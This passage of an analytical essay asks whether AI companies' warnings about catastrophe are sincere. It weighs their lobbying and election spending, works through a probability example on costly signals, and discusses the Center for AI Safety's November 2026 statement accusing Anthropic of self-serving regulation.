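OpenAI and Google signed warnings of extinction and then lobbied much as Meta did. Their lobbying is hard to reconcile with the theory that they wanted strict licences to keep competitors out, because they opposed strict rules when they had a chance to support them. It fits the distraction theory better. It is also consistent with some executives worrying about AI while their companies' lobbyists resist regulation, as lobbyists usually do. Anthropic's record is more compatible with real concern, although the company has also tried to make the rules easier for itself.

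### Money for lobbying and elections

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies known for their warnings, spent far less on federal lobbying in 2024 than Meta did. OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million, compared with about $24 million for Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Political donations reveal more about what executives want. In August 2025, Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised about $125 million that year and favours a single, light set of national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he also co-wrote the November 2026 memo that called for limits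 on superintelligence.

By early 2026, Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections. That February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with both fear of AI and a desire for rules that suit Anthropic. It was small for the company, which raised about 4,000 times as much when it went public in November.

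### How much should an action change our minds?

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that an insincere person would lose too much by copying. A speech is easier to copy. In June 2026, for instance, newspapers around the world reported that Anthropic wanted a global pause on AI development. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that the company had only written that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or pause. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the wording deliberately vague. Anthropic's statement doesn't commit it to anything, so a company with no real concern could have published it too.

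A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a warning hurts the company that gives it. Suppose that of 200 AI companies, 100 sincerely fear catastrophe and 100 are strategic, meaning that they warn only when it helps them. A company picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being sincere.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sincere companies and 60 of 100 strategic ones give a speech about catastrophe. Of the 140 companies that give one, 80 are sincere, so a speech raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50 to 57 percent. Suppose also that 40 of the sincere companies delay a valuable model for safety reasons, but only 5 of the strategic ones do. Of the 45 companies that delay, 40 are sincere, so a delay raises the probability from 50 to 89 percent.

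An action is stronger evidence of sincerity the more likely sincere companies are to take it compared with insincere ones. In this example, sincere companies are 1.3 times as likely to give a speech and eight times as likely to delay a model. Most sincere companies don't delay, so not delaying is much weaker evidence than delaying, and it lowers the probability of sincerity only to 39 percent.

The result is sensitive to how easily a strategic company could justify a delay. If 20 percent of strategic companies would delay, because they needed more time anyway or wanted to calm their employees, a delay would raise the probability of sincerity to only 67 percent. Someone who initially believed that only one company in five was sincere would also end up at 67 percent after a delay, using the original figures. People who start with different assumptions can therefore disagree about whether to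 believe a company even when they agree about what it did.

Besides delaying the training of its next model, Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. These decisions probably cost Anthropic some sales. But a company might also hold back a model with dangerous hacking abilities to avoid lawsuits, and its caution could help it win business from banks and governments. The decisions are better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though probably weaker evidence than the delay in the example.

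Support for a law can also be evidence of sincerity, but only if the law would hurt the company and has a realistic chance of passing. When Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block training, Congress was unlikely to grant it that year. His request will be better evidence in 2027 if lawmakers take up such a bill and Anthropic's lobbyists have to decide whether to defend the parts that would restrict the company.

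### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support. The statement ends by rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The center had also released the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed.

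The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges against Anthropic from the Center for AI Safety's announcement: that it warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

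The first charge shows a conflict of interest but not dishonesty, because a company can sincerely believe that a technology is both profitable and dangerous. The second charge is true, and Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and its leaked draft give the third some support.

The signatories don't all object to the same thing. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The statement says Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", which Verdon could read as too much regulation and Soares as too little.

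Amodei had answered some of these criticisms in October, when he defended Anthropic's "race to the top" and listed the business it had given up for safety. In December he promised to support binding rules, but much of the statement is about what Anthropic has already done.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that builds superintelligence because it cannot stop its competitors has a duty to do everything it can to change that situation, and he thinks Anthropic falls well short. He also describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and later put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". Soares complains that Amodei understates the danger. An executive who was exaggerating it for publicity would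 probably have answered yes to Cooper's question.

### Sincere warnings can still produce self-serving rules

A law can be expensive, badly designed and favourable to one industry even if its supporters have good motives. In 1977, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Many environmentalists supported the rule because they wanted cleaner air. Mining companies and unions in the eastern United States supported it because it protected their high-sulphur coal from competition with cleaner western coal.

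AI rules could have similar effects. Compulsory outside tests would be easiest for companies that already have large safety teams. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would hardly affect Anthropic or OpenAI, which run their best models on computers they control, but it could bar models that anyone can download. Federal override of state laws would save every large developer money, whether or not its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

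Not all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic so clearly. The 60- to 90-day wait would affect the leading companies first and might give others time to catch up. A government with the power to block training could also use it against Anthropic, which has already had public disputes with the Trump administration.

Lawmakers can judge each of these measures by what it would do, including who would pay for it and who would be exempt. Even an honest executive may ask for an override that leaves the public less protected, and a useful safety test may be proposed by a dishonest one. Trahan could drop the suspension of state laws from her bill without deciding whether any executive was sincere.
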